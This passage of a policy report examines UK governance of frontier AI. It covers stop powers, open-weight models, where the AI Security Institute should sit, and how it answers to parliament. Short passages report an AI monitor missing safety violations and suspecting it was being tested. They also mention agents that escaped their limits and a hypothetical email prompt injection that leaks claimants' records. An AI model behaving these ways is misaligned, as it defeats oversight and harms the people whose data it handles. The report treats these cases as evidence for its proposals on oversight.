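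Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The Commerce Department's directive in June had led it to withdraw two models, and Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists a court ruling that struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Hashim, who is harsh about the draft, reads it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. Giving an American regulator a wide power to stop systems would be risky, since the president can probably dismiss its leaders at will. Britain could reduce this danger by giving the power to a protected regulator rather than a minister and having a judge review each use within days.

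Anthropic did not abandon the draft after the leak. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in a statement that the draft translated the company's June proposals into legislative language (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said some newer ideas were still too fresh to draft. Stanciuc reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

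### Amodei's November proposals

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

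The stop power he proposes differs from the October draft in three ways. It would cover training and internal use as well as release. The test would be an "unacceptable risk to the public", and the risk would not have to be imminent. The government would act through a "well-defined administrative process", which suggests an agency decision rather than a lawsuit. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued, and agrees with him on both the federal minimum and liability.

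The speed limit, a new kind of restriction, would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. To enforce the limit, a regulator would need detailed evidence of which model wrote which piece of research code. A company could also improve its models in small steps and argue that no single step was significant.

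Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group used a model to estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could measure that more easily than it could judge whether a model's risk was acceptable, provided it could tell research from other uses.

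Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. The phrase "unacceptable risk" is open to such disputes. The business committee recommends that the government decide in advance what risk it will accept. Otherwise, the regulator will have to make that policy during an emergency.

Other critics object that the proposal comes from the AI industry. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an earlier essay in which Amodei compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which 20 organisations asked the Senate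 to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Amodei's November essay partly meets Karpf's first point by asking for legal powers, but does little about the second. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to read the clauses closely, but not a sufficient reason to reject them. For example, Anthropic's two proposals would both let the government block dangerous models, but a regulator could use one far more easily than the other.

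### Stopping too little and stopping too much

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft at once, but judged that it could wait and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, less than five months after the first, killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later.

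In April 2010, European authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days after ash from an Icelandic volcano spread across it. Airlines cancelled some 100,000 flights and lost an estimated $1.7 billion in revenue. Regulators had never agreed how much ash an engine could safely take in, so they did not allow flying in any ash. They reopened the airspace once they and the manufacturers had settled on a limit. Scientists later found that the early ash could have damaged aircraft, so the first days of closure may well have been right, but a limit agreed in advance would probably have shortened the closure.

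The public is much more likely to notice when a regulator wrongly allows a model than when it wrongly stops one. Wrongly allowing a model may lead to victims and an inquiry. The losses from wrongly stopping one fall on patients who wait longer for a drug or small firms that go without a cheaper product, and few of them will know why. A regulator worried about its reputation will therefore tend to stop too many models after a disaster. It may stop too few before one, when ministers are courting investment.

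A stop clause for Britain could limit both mistakes:

- The regulator can impose a hold of up to 14 days if it has reasonable grounds to expect catastrophic harm, judged against a published government standard.
- A judge with a technical adviser reviews the hold within three working days, and weighs the harm from releasing the model as well as the harm from delaying it.
- Extending the hold takes a court order for up to 45 days at a time. The regulator must show that the risk is probably above the government's limit, but not that harm is imminent.
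- The order uses the narrowest measure that would work, such as switching off one capability, limiting the model to approved customers or returning users to the previous version.
- The regulator publishes its reasons within a week, leaving out dangerous details.

The rule that the regulator should use the narrowest measure that deals with the problem matters most for models already in use. A hospital that relies on a model could suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the fault that prompted it. If the model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can usually restore the previous version within hours, as long as the regulator has required it to keep that version ready.

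Companies might ask for compensation if a hold turns out to be unnecessary. Compensation for a two-week hold, at $233 million, could exceed a regulator's annual budget, and a regulator that had to pay it would rarely order a hold. Compensation should be available only where the regulator acted in bad faith. A company that did nothing wrong would otherwise have to bear the loss, which is another reason to keep the first hold short.

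### Companies in the United States and China

British orders can still have some effect even though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee places most leading developers beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The largest American developers have staff and customers in Britain. Many of those customers use models through cloud companies with British data centres, and a court could order those companies to stop supplying a particular model, much as it can order an app store to remove a service under the Online Safety Act.

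The value of the British market limits how much a fine can achieve. Suppose the $40 billion company earns 4 per cent of its revenue in Britain, or $1.6 billion a year. A $4 billion fine equals two and a half years of British sales, so the company might prefer to leave. A fine at the EU's rate would equal nine months of British sales, and the company would be more likely to pay it. Companies with nothing in Britain can ignore a fine, as 4chan did when it was fined £20,000. Fines also carry a political risk, because in February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that fined American technology companies in ways he considered unfair.

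A power to halt training would reach even less, because most frontier training takes place abroad. A British court could do little about a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia beyond giving orders to the company's British staff. Blocking a model in Britain also does not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a British hospital. Britain depends on the country where the developer is based to address these risks, and the most useful thing it can offer that country is good evidence. A statute could let the regulator send AISI's findings to a foreign authority within 24 hours and ask it to act.

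Chinese developers are harder to influence, since most have few staff or assets in Britain. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main model, so anyone in Italy could still download it and run it privately.

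### Models that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, no order can bring back the copies. A regulator can tell hosting sites to remove the files, tell British cloud companies not to run the model and warn organisations that use it. These steps would reduce casual use but would not stop a determined criminal, who needs only one copy and can usually remove the safeguards with modest extra training.

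A test of imminent harm works especially badly here, because publication cannot be reversed and the harm may come months later, when someone finds a dangerous use. By the time the regulator could prove that an attack was close, it would be too late to prevent publication.

The law should therefore treat publishing a model's weights differently from offering the model on the company's own computers. It could require a company to give eight weeks' notice before publishing the weights of a frontier model, and let the regulator forbid publication if tests of a version without safeguards showed a risk above the government's limit. It would also help if the company first offered the model through its own service for a few months and fixed any problems before publishing the weights.

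Refusing permission to release an open model harms the people who would have used it. Universities and small companies use open models because they are cheap and can be studied and adapted, and organisations with sensitive data can run them without sending anything to an American company. A rule that covered every open model would reduce these benefits for little gain in safety. It should cover only models near the frontier, and the regulator should review the threshold each year, since a model that is alarming now may add nothing to what people can already download in 2028.

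Britain cannot apply even this rule to a developer in China with no British business. But if open models keep trailing the best closed ones by several months, AISI can test closed models and warn of capabilities that will soon be in models anyone can download. If AISI finds that a new closed model can break into a common type of hospital software, the health service has until an open model can do the same to fix the software. This only works if hospitals get the warning and have the money to act on it, and no order to an AI company can guarantee that.

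## Dividing work with a prime minister's AI office

A warning about hospital software is useful only if somebody can make the health service act on it. AISI has no authority over the rest of government, so it has to persuade someone who does, which in Britain usually means the prime minister. Since July 2026, AISI and the people whose job is to spread AI through public services have both been in the prime minister's department, under the same minister.

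### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham abolished the science and technology department, DSIT, in his first week as prime minister. Rishi Sunak had created it three years earlier to give science and technology their own seat in cabinet. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, says many people respected the department, but quotes a critic who listed low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies. Ministers argued that technology is part of every industry and public service, so it should not have its own department.

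On 22 July the Cabinet Office announced OPMC. It houses the AI Taskforce, No. 10 and its new Manchester branch, No. 10 North, and the officials who serve the prime minister and cabinet. AISI moved to the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public sector use of AI.

Ball reports that the business department took on AI adoption and emerging technologies, while the culture department got the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for public services. He doubts that the AI minister oversees much of this from day to day. A consultant who works with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. AISI seems to have escaped the worst of the disruption, since it tested GPT-6 Astra in time for the launch on 3 September.

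The Taskforce's job is mainly to promote AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity". In the same announcement, Narayan spoke of securing the country, but safety is not in the stated remit.

### Who reports to whom

Several people can reasonably say that they lead the Taskforce:

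- Lord Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham.
- Narayan leads it as the responsible minister. He attends cabinet but is not a full member.
- Ollie Ilott, a civil servant, has led its staff as director general since August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He was AISI's director in its early years.

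The Taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant. It sits in OPMC with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state.

AISI's reporting line is less clear. The July announcements moved responsibility for it to the prime minister's department but did not put it under the Taskforce. In practice, Narayan speaks for AISI in parliament, so the people who test AI and the people who promote it both report to the prime minister through him.

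Narayan has given two reasons for his seat in cabinet. In July he said AI was at the cabinet table so that Britain could "reindustrialise with AI", secure itself and support its public services. In his October speech at Imperial College, he said Burnham gave him the seat because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. Both may be true, but a test result will eventually force him to choose between them.

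Some people have also worked for both the prime minister and AISI. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, both full-time roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Narayan thanking her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres. Leung then took up her present posts at AISI and the Taskforce, and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister in due course.

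There is no sign that Leung softened any findings. AISI published its account of Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, while she still held both her old posts. But a person who advises on the strategy and helps to run the tests will sometimes have to judge evidence that contradicts her own advice, and outsiders can't see the results AISI doesn't publish.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

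On 29 November, AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could supervise it (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Part of their evidence was AISI's finding, reported by Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 5.3.

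They also described how much AI companies now use AI to build AI, and *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure different things. High spending on agents does not prove that the agents are doing good research.

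Control was the weakest area. The directors wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested as a reviewer of other AI activity, missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of transcripts. This rose to 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought behind them, perhaps because the reasoning persuaded it. Companies that use models to monitor other models could get a false sense of security from a reviewer that misses half the violations. The model also suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in everyday use.

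The directors said they remained "highly uncertain" about their overall conclusion. Politicians often leave out such caveats, but The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham reading this one to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. His office posted his statement at 3.14 that afternoon and the letter ten minutes later. He had already discussed the risks with AISI in the preceding days, and on the Saturday he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So the letter was probably more a written version of what AISI had been telling him, prepared with publication in mind, than a surprise warning.

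Burnham soon announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in mid-December. But Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and did not announce a legal duty for them to give AISI their models.

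The episode is strong evidence that AISI can reach the prime minister. It is weaker evidence that AISI can publish findings the government would not welcome, because the warning supported an international initiative that Burnham was launching the same day. A letter reporting that the Taskforce's favourite project was unsafe would be a better test.

### Why AISI might want to stay close

Authority over other departments is probably the best reason to give work to the prime minister's AI office. Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service, founded in 2011, succeeded early on because the Cabinet Office could pressure reluctant departments on its behalf. After an attack that was probably AI-enabled forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline in late November 2026, Burnham had the cabinet secretary commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. An outside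 body could have recommended such a review, but departments might have taken months to agree to it.

Closeness also helps AISI combine its test results with intelligence. Burnham told MPs that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, a figure based on reports to the National Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister needs the centre's evidence of how attackers are using AI models alongside AISI's evidence of what the models can do. Seeing only one could easily lead a prime minister to overreact or do too little.

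The Taskforce needs AISI too. The Taskforce leads on AI in the public sector, where a bad purchase could expose millions of people's records. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. AISI needs to check that the models doing this work are not dangerous themselves, which is easier before the government signs a contract than after.

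Supporters of the present arrangement can also argue that safety and growth go together. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it. This is very likely right over ten years, but a minister with an announcement due in ten days may see safety and growth as conflicting.

This conflict matters even if nobody suppresses a report. Officials who promote AI can ask for another check, delay publication until after an announcement, or direct next year's funding to less awkward research. Testers who report to the same minister can also learn to avoid certain subjects without anyone telling them to.

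Narayan's statement to parliament in September shows a mild form of the problem. He had to report that AI agents had escaped their limits at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in AISI's own tests. He opened with AI's promise for growth, then disclosed the incidents in some detail and said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He may well have been right, but the minister in charge of promoting AI was also judging how much the public should worry about an accident at a body he oversees.

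### Two American agencies that promoted what they policed

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1957 it published a study estimating that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Scientists updated the work in 1964 and 1965 for the much larger reactors that companies were planning, and some of their estimates reached 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, after critics threatened to sue for it.

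By then the AEC was in trouble over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core if it loses its normal water supply. Small-scale tests had gone badly. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the official safety rules. The division that controlled much of the money for safety research also developed new reactors, and it tended to favour that work.

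Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development. The split gave the safety regulator its own leaders and budget, but most of its staff came from the AEC and brought their habits. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

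The offshore oil case is closer to Britain's present arrangement. The Minerals Management Service policed safety, but it also sold drilling rights and collected the income, which brought the federal government billions of dollars a year. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A presidential commission found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety for years. It also said that the White House had opposed a 2003 attempt to make companies report more about their risks.

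The interior secretary ordered the agency's break-up within a month of the explosion, and by October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The commission had recommended a more independent safety agency whose head served a fixed term, but the leasing and safety offices still answered to the same assistant secretary. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the restructured safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

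People exaggerate the danger of having one agency both promote and regulate an industry because the agencies they remember are the ones that failed. The Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, and flying became far safer in that time. Airlines lose customers after a crash, so promoters of aviation have a strong reason to care about safety. This incentive is weaker for AI companies because customers often can't tell which model caused a harm, or whether any model did.

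Separation also has a drawback, because a regulator with no responsibility for a technology's benefits may ask for too much proof of safety. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it did not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. This objection to separation is weaker for AISI, because AISI cannot refuse anyone a licence.

In every government, someone has to weigh safety against growth. After 1975, only the president and Congress oversaw both the safety and the growth of American nuclear power, while an assistant secretary still oversaw both for offshore oil. Britain would do better to weigh the two in Burnham's new cabinet committee than in Narayan's office. Ministers could still choose growth, but they would see the testers' findings before anyone had weighed them against it.

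### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The government cites the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model for its AI unit, because it had power and a clear line to the prime minister. The comparison is partly fair. Vallance proposed the taskforce in spring 2020, and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it and reported to Boris Johnson. Within months it had secured access to several vaccines, before anyone knew which would work.

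The unit bought the vaccines, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, an executive agency of the health department, decided whether they were safe. This separation did not slow the programme down much. The agency's scientists examined trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, ahead of the United States and the European Union.

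The separation proved useful the following spring, when regulators found a possible link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots. The vaccine was a source of national pride, and Johnson's government had promoted it heavily, but the people who had bought it did not decide how to describe the risk. On 7 April 2021 the regulators explained the evidence at a public briefing, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 be offered a different vaccine.

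The Vaccine Taskforce also had a much simpler job than the AI Taskforce. It had to obtain vaccines that worked, an aim most people agreed on, whereas the AI Taskforce has to raise growth, change public services and carry out a whole strategy, with no obvious end point. A faithful copy of the vaccine model would have the AI Taskforce report directly to Burnham and put AISI somewhere else.

### Japan keeps its testers outside

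Under a law passed in May 2025, Japan's prime minister heads an AI Strategic Headquarters whose members are the cabinet's ministers. The headquarters prepared a national AI plan, which the cabinet approved that December. The law is mostly about promoting AI. It lets the government investigate uses that harm people's rights and give companies guidance, but not fine them.

The country's AI Safety Institute works from a public agency outside the headquarters, so its staff do not work for the people who wrote the national plan. The institute is still not far from political influence, because ministries coordinate its programme, with the Cabinet Office in a leading role.

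Japan is only moderate evidence for separation. Its institute has focused much of its effort on AI testing guides and has published fewer alarming findings about particular frontier models than AISI has, so nobody yet knows how the headquarters would treat such a finding.

### Three places to put the testers

Suppose the Taskforce plans to announce on Monday that every job centre will use a new AI agent to answer claimants' emails. On the Thursday before, AISI finds that in 3 of 100 test runs, an instruction hidden in one email makes the agent send other claimants' records to a stranger.

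If AISI were a team inside the Taskforce, its director could tell Ilott within minutes, and engineers could start repairs that evening. The Taskforce would also decide whether 3 per cent was bad enough to postpone the launch. It might decide well, but the prime minister could attend the launch without knowing there had been a problem.

In the second arrangement, the Taskforce would sponsor AISI. A sponsor funds a public body, recommends its leaders to ministers and monitors its performance, but doesn't manage its daily work. AISI would write and own its finding, but its staff would know that the Taskforce, whose launch they had spoiled, was about to set AISI's next budget. Sponsorship is common in Britain and works tolerably well when the sponsor has no stake in the results, but the Taskforce would have a stake in AISI's.

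In the third, AISI would be a separate body with a different sponsor and a written agreement with the Taskforce. It would send the finding to the Taskforce and the prime minister's office at the same time. The Taskforce could correct facts, propose a repair or argue that the benefits justified the risk, but it could not hold the finding back. This takes longer to set up and produces more paperwork, and the two sides might come to treat each other as opponents.

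| | Inside the Taskforce | Sponsored by the Taskforce | Outside, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a bad result first | The Taskforce | AISI, then the Taskforce | AISI, then the Taskforce and the prime minister's office together |
| Who chooses the tests | The Taskforce | AISI, with an eye on its sponsor | AISI, with some time reserved for requests |
| Who influences its budget | The Taskforce | The Taskforce | A different sponsor |
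| Speed of a joint repair | Hours | Hours to days | Hours to days, if the agreement covers it |
| Where safety meets growth | The Taskforce's managers | The AI minister | The prime minister and cabinet |
| Main danger | Nobody else hears the finding | AISI avoids awkward work | The Taskforce stops consulting AISI |

AISI today is somewhere between the first two columns. It has its own directors and publishes under its own name, but it shares a minister and a department with the Taskforce.

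The third arrangement is the best of these for Britain. The security minister would be a reasonable sponsor, since AISI already works with the intelligence agencies and the post carries no duty to promote AI, but a security minister might want to classify too much. The arrangement would also depend heavily on the agreement, because AISI would be useless, however independent, if the Taskforce never consulted it.

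### How the Office for Budget Responsibility works with the Treasury

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts Britain's economy and public finances, works every week with a powerful department, the Treasury, and still gives it unwelcome news. Chancellors used to publish their own forecasts, which tended to be too optimistic. George Osborne set up the OBR in May 2010, and a 2011 act made it permanent.

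The chancellor decides policy and normally gives the OBR ten weeks' notice of a Budget. Officials in the Treasury and other departments estimate what each measure will cost, and the OBR challenges their estimates until it is satisfied or says publicly that it isn't. The act gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does its job and a right to any government information it reasonably needs, but it is not allowed to examine what alternative policies would do. A published memorandum covers practical details, such as timetables and who shares what with whom, and the OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers.

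The temporary Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began too close to the Treasury, working in its building with its staff. In June 2010 the OBR released a forecast of public sector job losses early, on a day when Prime Minister David Cameron faced questions about them in parliament, and he used the figures in his answers. The OBR denied timing the release to help him, but the episode damaged its reputation in its second month. It later moved to another building.

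Its later troubles are useful to anyone drafting a similar agreement for AISI:

- In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast to publish beside them, although it had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar and government borrowing costs rose sharply. An act of 2024 now makes the OBR produce its own report if a government announces very large measures without one.
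- In October 2024 the OBR reported that the Treasury had failed to tell it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending before the March Budget. It had a legal right to the information but did not know what to ask for.
- In November 2025 the OBR accidentally put its Budget report online before the chancellor had begun her speech. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within days.

An outside safety body needs the right to start work without an invitation, security at least as good as a government department's, and a duty on the prime minister's AI office to volunteer information to it.

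AISI has less leverage over the government than the OBR does. Investors read the OBR's forecasts and may sell government bonds the same day if a chancellor ignores them, but nobody penalises a government in a similar way for ignoring AISI. The OBR also gets most of its evidence from other officials, whereas AISI depends on private companies. AISI would therefore need clearer rules on publication than the OBR has, because publicity is its main means of applying pressure.

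The ban on examining alternative policies only partly suits AISI. AISI should not judge whether job centres should use AI at all, which is for ministers to decide. But it should be free to report that a different model, or the same model with fewer permissions, would have leaked fewer records.

### What the agreement should say

An agreement between AISI and the Taskforce could fit on three or four pages:

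1. AISI chooses its own tests, within the government's published priorities. The Taskforce may ask for others, taking up to a fifth of AISI's testing time, and both sides publish a list of the requests once any secrets are out.
2. AISI's director meets the prime minister at least every three months, and can reach the prime minister's office at any hour about an urgent risk. Nobody in the Taskforce has to approve the contact or attend.
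3. AISI publishes without clearance from the Taskforce or its ministers. The Taskforce sees a report about a government project 48 hours before publication and may correct facts. Intelligence officials alone check for dangerous details.
4. The Taskforce tells AISI about any plan to use a frontier model in an important public service at least eight weeks before signing a contract. AISI can begin a test without being asked.
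5. AISI gives the Taskforce its conclusions but not the companies' confidential material.
6. Nobody holds a post in both bodies. Each appoints a liaison officer, who may attend the other's meetings but does not vote or manage staff there.
7. In an emergency the government's crisis committee, COBR, takes the decisions. The National Cyber Security Centre runs the technical response to an attack, AISI explains the model's behaviour and deals with its provider, and the Taskforce tells departments which AI tools to switch off.

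The rule on confidential material is important because AISI learns about companies' unreleased models and their faults, while the Taskforce carries out a strategy that relies on the same companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services. Officials could use a company's weaknesses to bargain over a contract, or tell a favoured supplier about a rival's plans. Companies would share less with AISI if they thought either was possible.

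The limit of a fifth is arbitrary, and some government projects will need more. But without a limit, AISI could gradually become the Taskforce's quality-control team. Burnham has already given AISI the jobs of preparing international standards and lending expertise to other countries, on top of its testing. Each task is sensible, but the same hundred or so technical staff have to do all of them.

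Emergencies need the most preparation. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, while the Taskforce leads what the Cabinet Office calls "wider work". That could leave three bodies waiting for one another while an agent spreads through hospital computers. The agreement should name the duty officers and require a joint exercise twice a year. It should also cover emergencies that AISI itself causes, as it did last summer. AISI should then hand over its records and answer questions, and the National Cyber Security Centre should direct the technical work without it.

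AISI and the Taskforce could adopt these terms within weeks, without an act of parliament. But while both belong to one department, the agreement would not be legally binding and their minister could set it aside, though publishing it would make doing so more embarrassing. A later statute could give legal force to the most important terms, especially the right to publish, the right to begin a test and the Taskforce's duty to share its plans. The OBR's memorandum is not legally binding either, but it works because it is backed by an act.

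## Making the body answer to parliament, the courts and the public

A statute that protects AISI from ministers also makes AISI harder for voters to control. The Transparency Taskforce, a campaign group, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that people can replace their politicians but "can't vote out bad regulators". The committee's report, *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), accepts that independence protects long-term decisions from lobbying and elections, but concludes that somebody must hold regulators to account for the powers they use on parliament's behalf.

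The objection is stronger for an AI body that can trigger a halt to a product with millions of users. Such a body could waste public money, misjudge a model or treat a company unfairly, and different people are good at spotting each of these failures. An auditor can find unused computers but can't say whether a biology test was sound. A judge can tell whether a company got a fair hearing but will rarely second-guess the science.

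### Auditing the money

AISI's spending is currently included in its department's accounts. A statutory body would normally publish its own audited accounts each year, and its chief executive would answer personally to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for its spending.

The National Audit Office checks such accounts and can also study whether a body uses its resources efficiently and effectively. It could examine, for example, whether AISI had bought far more computing power than its tests needed. By law it can't question the merits of government policy, and it has little expertise in judging whether an AI test measures what it should.

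Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, told the Lords inquiry that his office lacked the resources to examine every major regulator every three years and had no plan to do so. AISI's small size may not make a study much less likely, since Davies said his office had often chosen regulators for their influence rather than their budgets. An act could require a study within three years of AISI becoming independent.

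### Scrutinising its judgement

Select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who examine government, can demand documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers, but their demands are hard to enforce. When Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before one in 2018, the Commons eventually only admonished him.

Lack of time is again the larger problem. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee cites draft research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, which found that 36 of 116 statutory regulators were not called to give evidence to any committee between 2020 and 2023. The Lords committee had examined seven of the country's roughly 90 regulators in three years. At that rate, it would need almost 39 years to examine them all. The Lords committee concluded that committees mostly react to events.

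MPs have had trouble arranging to meet AISI. In a September letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when parliament was not sitting. It may have been busy with the incident it discovered on 28 July, but a committee chair shouldn't have to send a formal complaint to arrange a meeting.

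AISI's representatives gave evidence on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since kept its AI inquiry open to track promises and return to unanswered questions, which is close to the routine scrutiny the Lords wanted. Three days before Byrne's letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked the AI minister whether the rules on reporting AI incidents were adequate. Parliament should name one committee to lead on AISI and question it regularly, while leaving the others free to call it.

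Even a well-run hearing mainly shows whether a director can explain a decision. After the financial crisis, the Treasury Committee scrutinised the Financial Services Authority more closely by placing its own specialist advisers inside it in 2011 and 2013, while the regulator was writing reports on two failed banks. The advisers saw the papers, spoke to staff and read the drafts. Lord Tyrie, who chaired the committee, later wrote that they had considerable influence on the reports, though he was assessing his own committee's idea. Two advisers with security clearance could do the same at AISI, following one disputed test from the raw results to the published finding.

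Outside scientists should also review AISI's methods. The act that governs the Office for Budget Responsibility requires an outside review of its work at least every five years. Canada's former parliamentary budget officer carried out the first in 2014. Five years is too long to wait in AI, so AISI should have a review every two years. The reviewers would rerun a sample of tests and look closely at cases where AISI and a company had disagreed. Independent reviewers will be difficult to find, because many qualified people work for AI companies or receive research money from AISI. Foreign institutes could supply some.

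The Lords committee wanted a new statutory body, the Office for Regulatory Performance, to give parliament specialist help in scrutinising every regulator. Meg Hillier, who then chaired the Public Accounts Committee, warned that other scrutineers might decide this was no longer their job. Maddy Bishop of the Institute for Government thought the report's diagnosis was accurate but some of its proposals were underdeveloped.

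Ministers didn't take up the committee's recommendation for an independent overseer. The Conservative government replied in May 2024 with reforms that needed no legislation, and lost office in July. Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024) records that in September Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, said the new government would consider the whole subject afresh, but that its planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be that overseer. The office's main job was to help innovative businesses navigate regulation. Any act for AISI should therefore include the arrangements for scrutinising it.

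### Appeals and judicial review

A company that thinks a public body has treated it unlawfully can ask a court for judicial review. The judge considers whether the body had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and made a decision that a reasonable body could have made. The company must apply promptly, and normally within three months. If it wins, the court usually cancels the decision and tells the body to reconsider.

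In a full appeal, a tribunal can decide that the body was wrong and substitute its own decision. That protects companies better, but it takes longer and may leave judges choosing between rival experts on virology. Full appeals suit fines, because tribunals are used to assessing blame and sums of money. For AISI's published findings, judicial review is enough if the company has first had a chance to correct factual errors.

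Regulators find it harder to act fairly when some of their evidence is secret. In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to sell Giphy, a library of short animations. A tribunal rejected most of Meta's challenge in June 2022, but found that the CMA had wrongly withheld from Meta details of a rival's purchase of a similar company. The CMA reconsidered, disclosed more and reached the same conclusion four months later.

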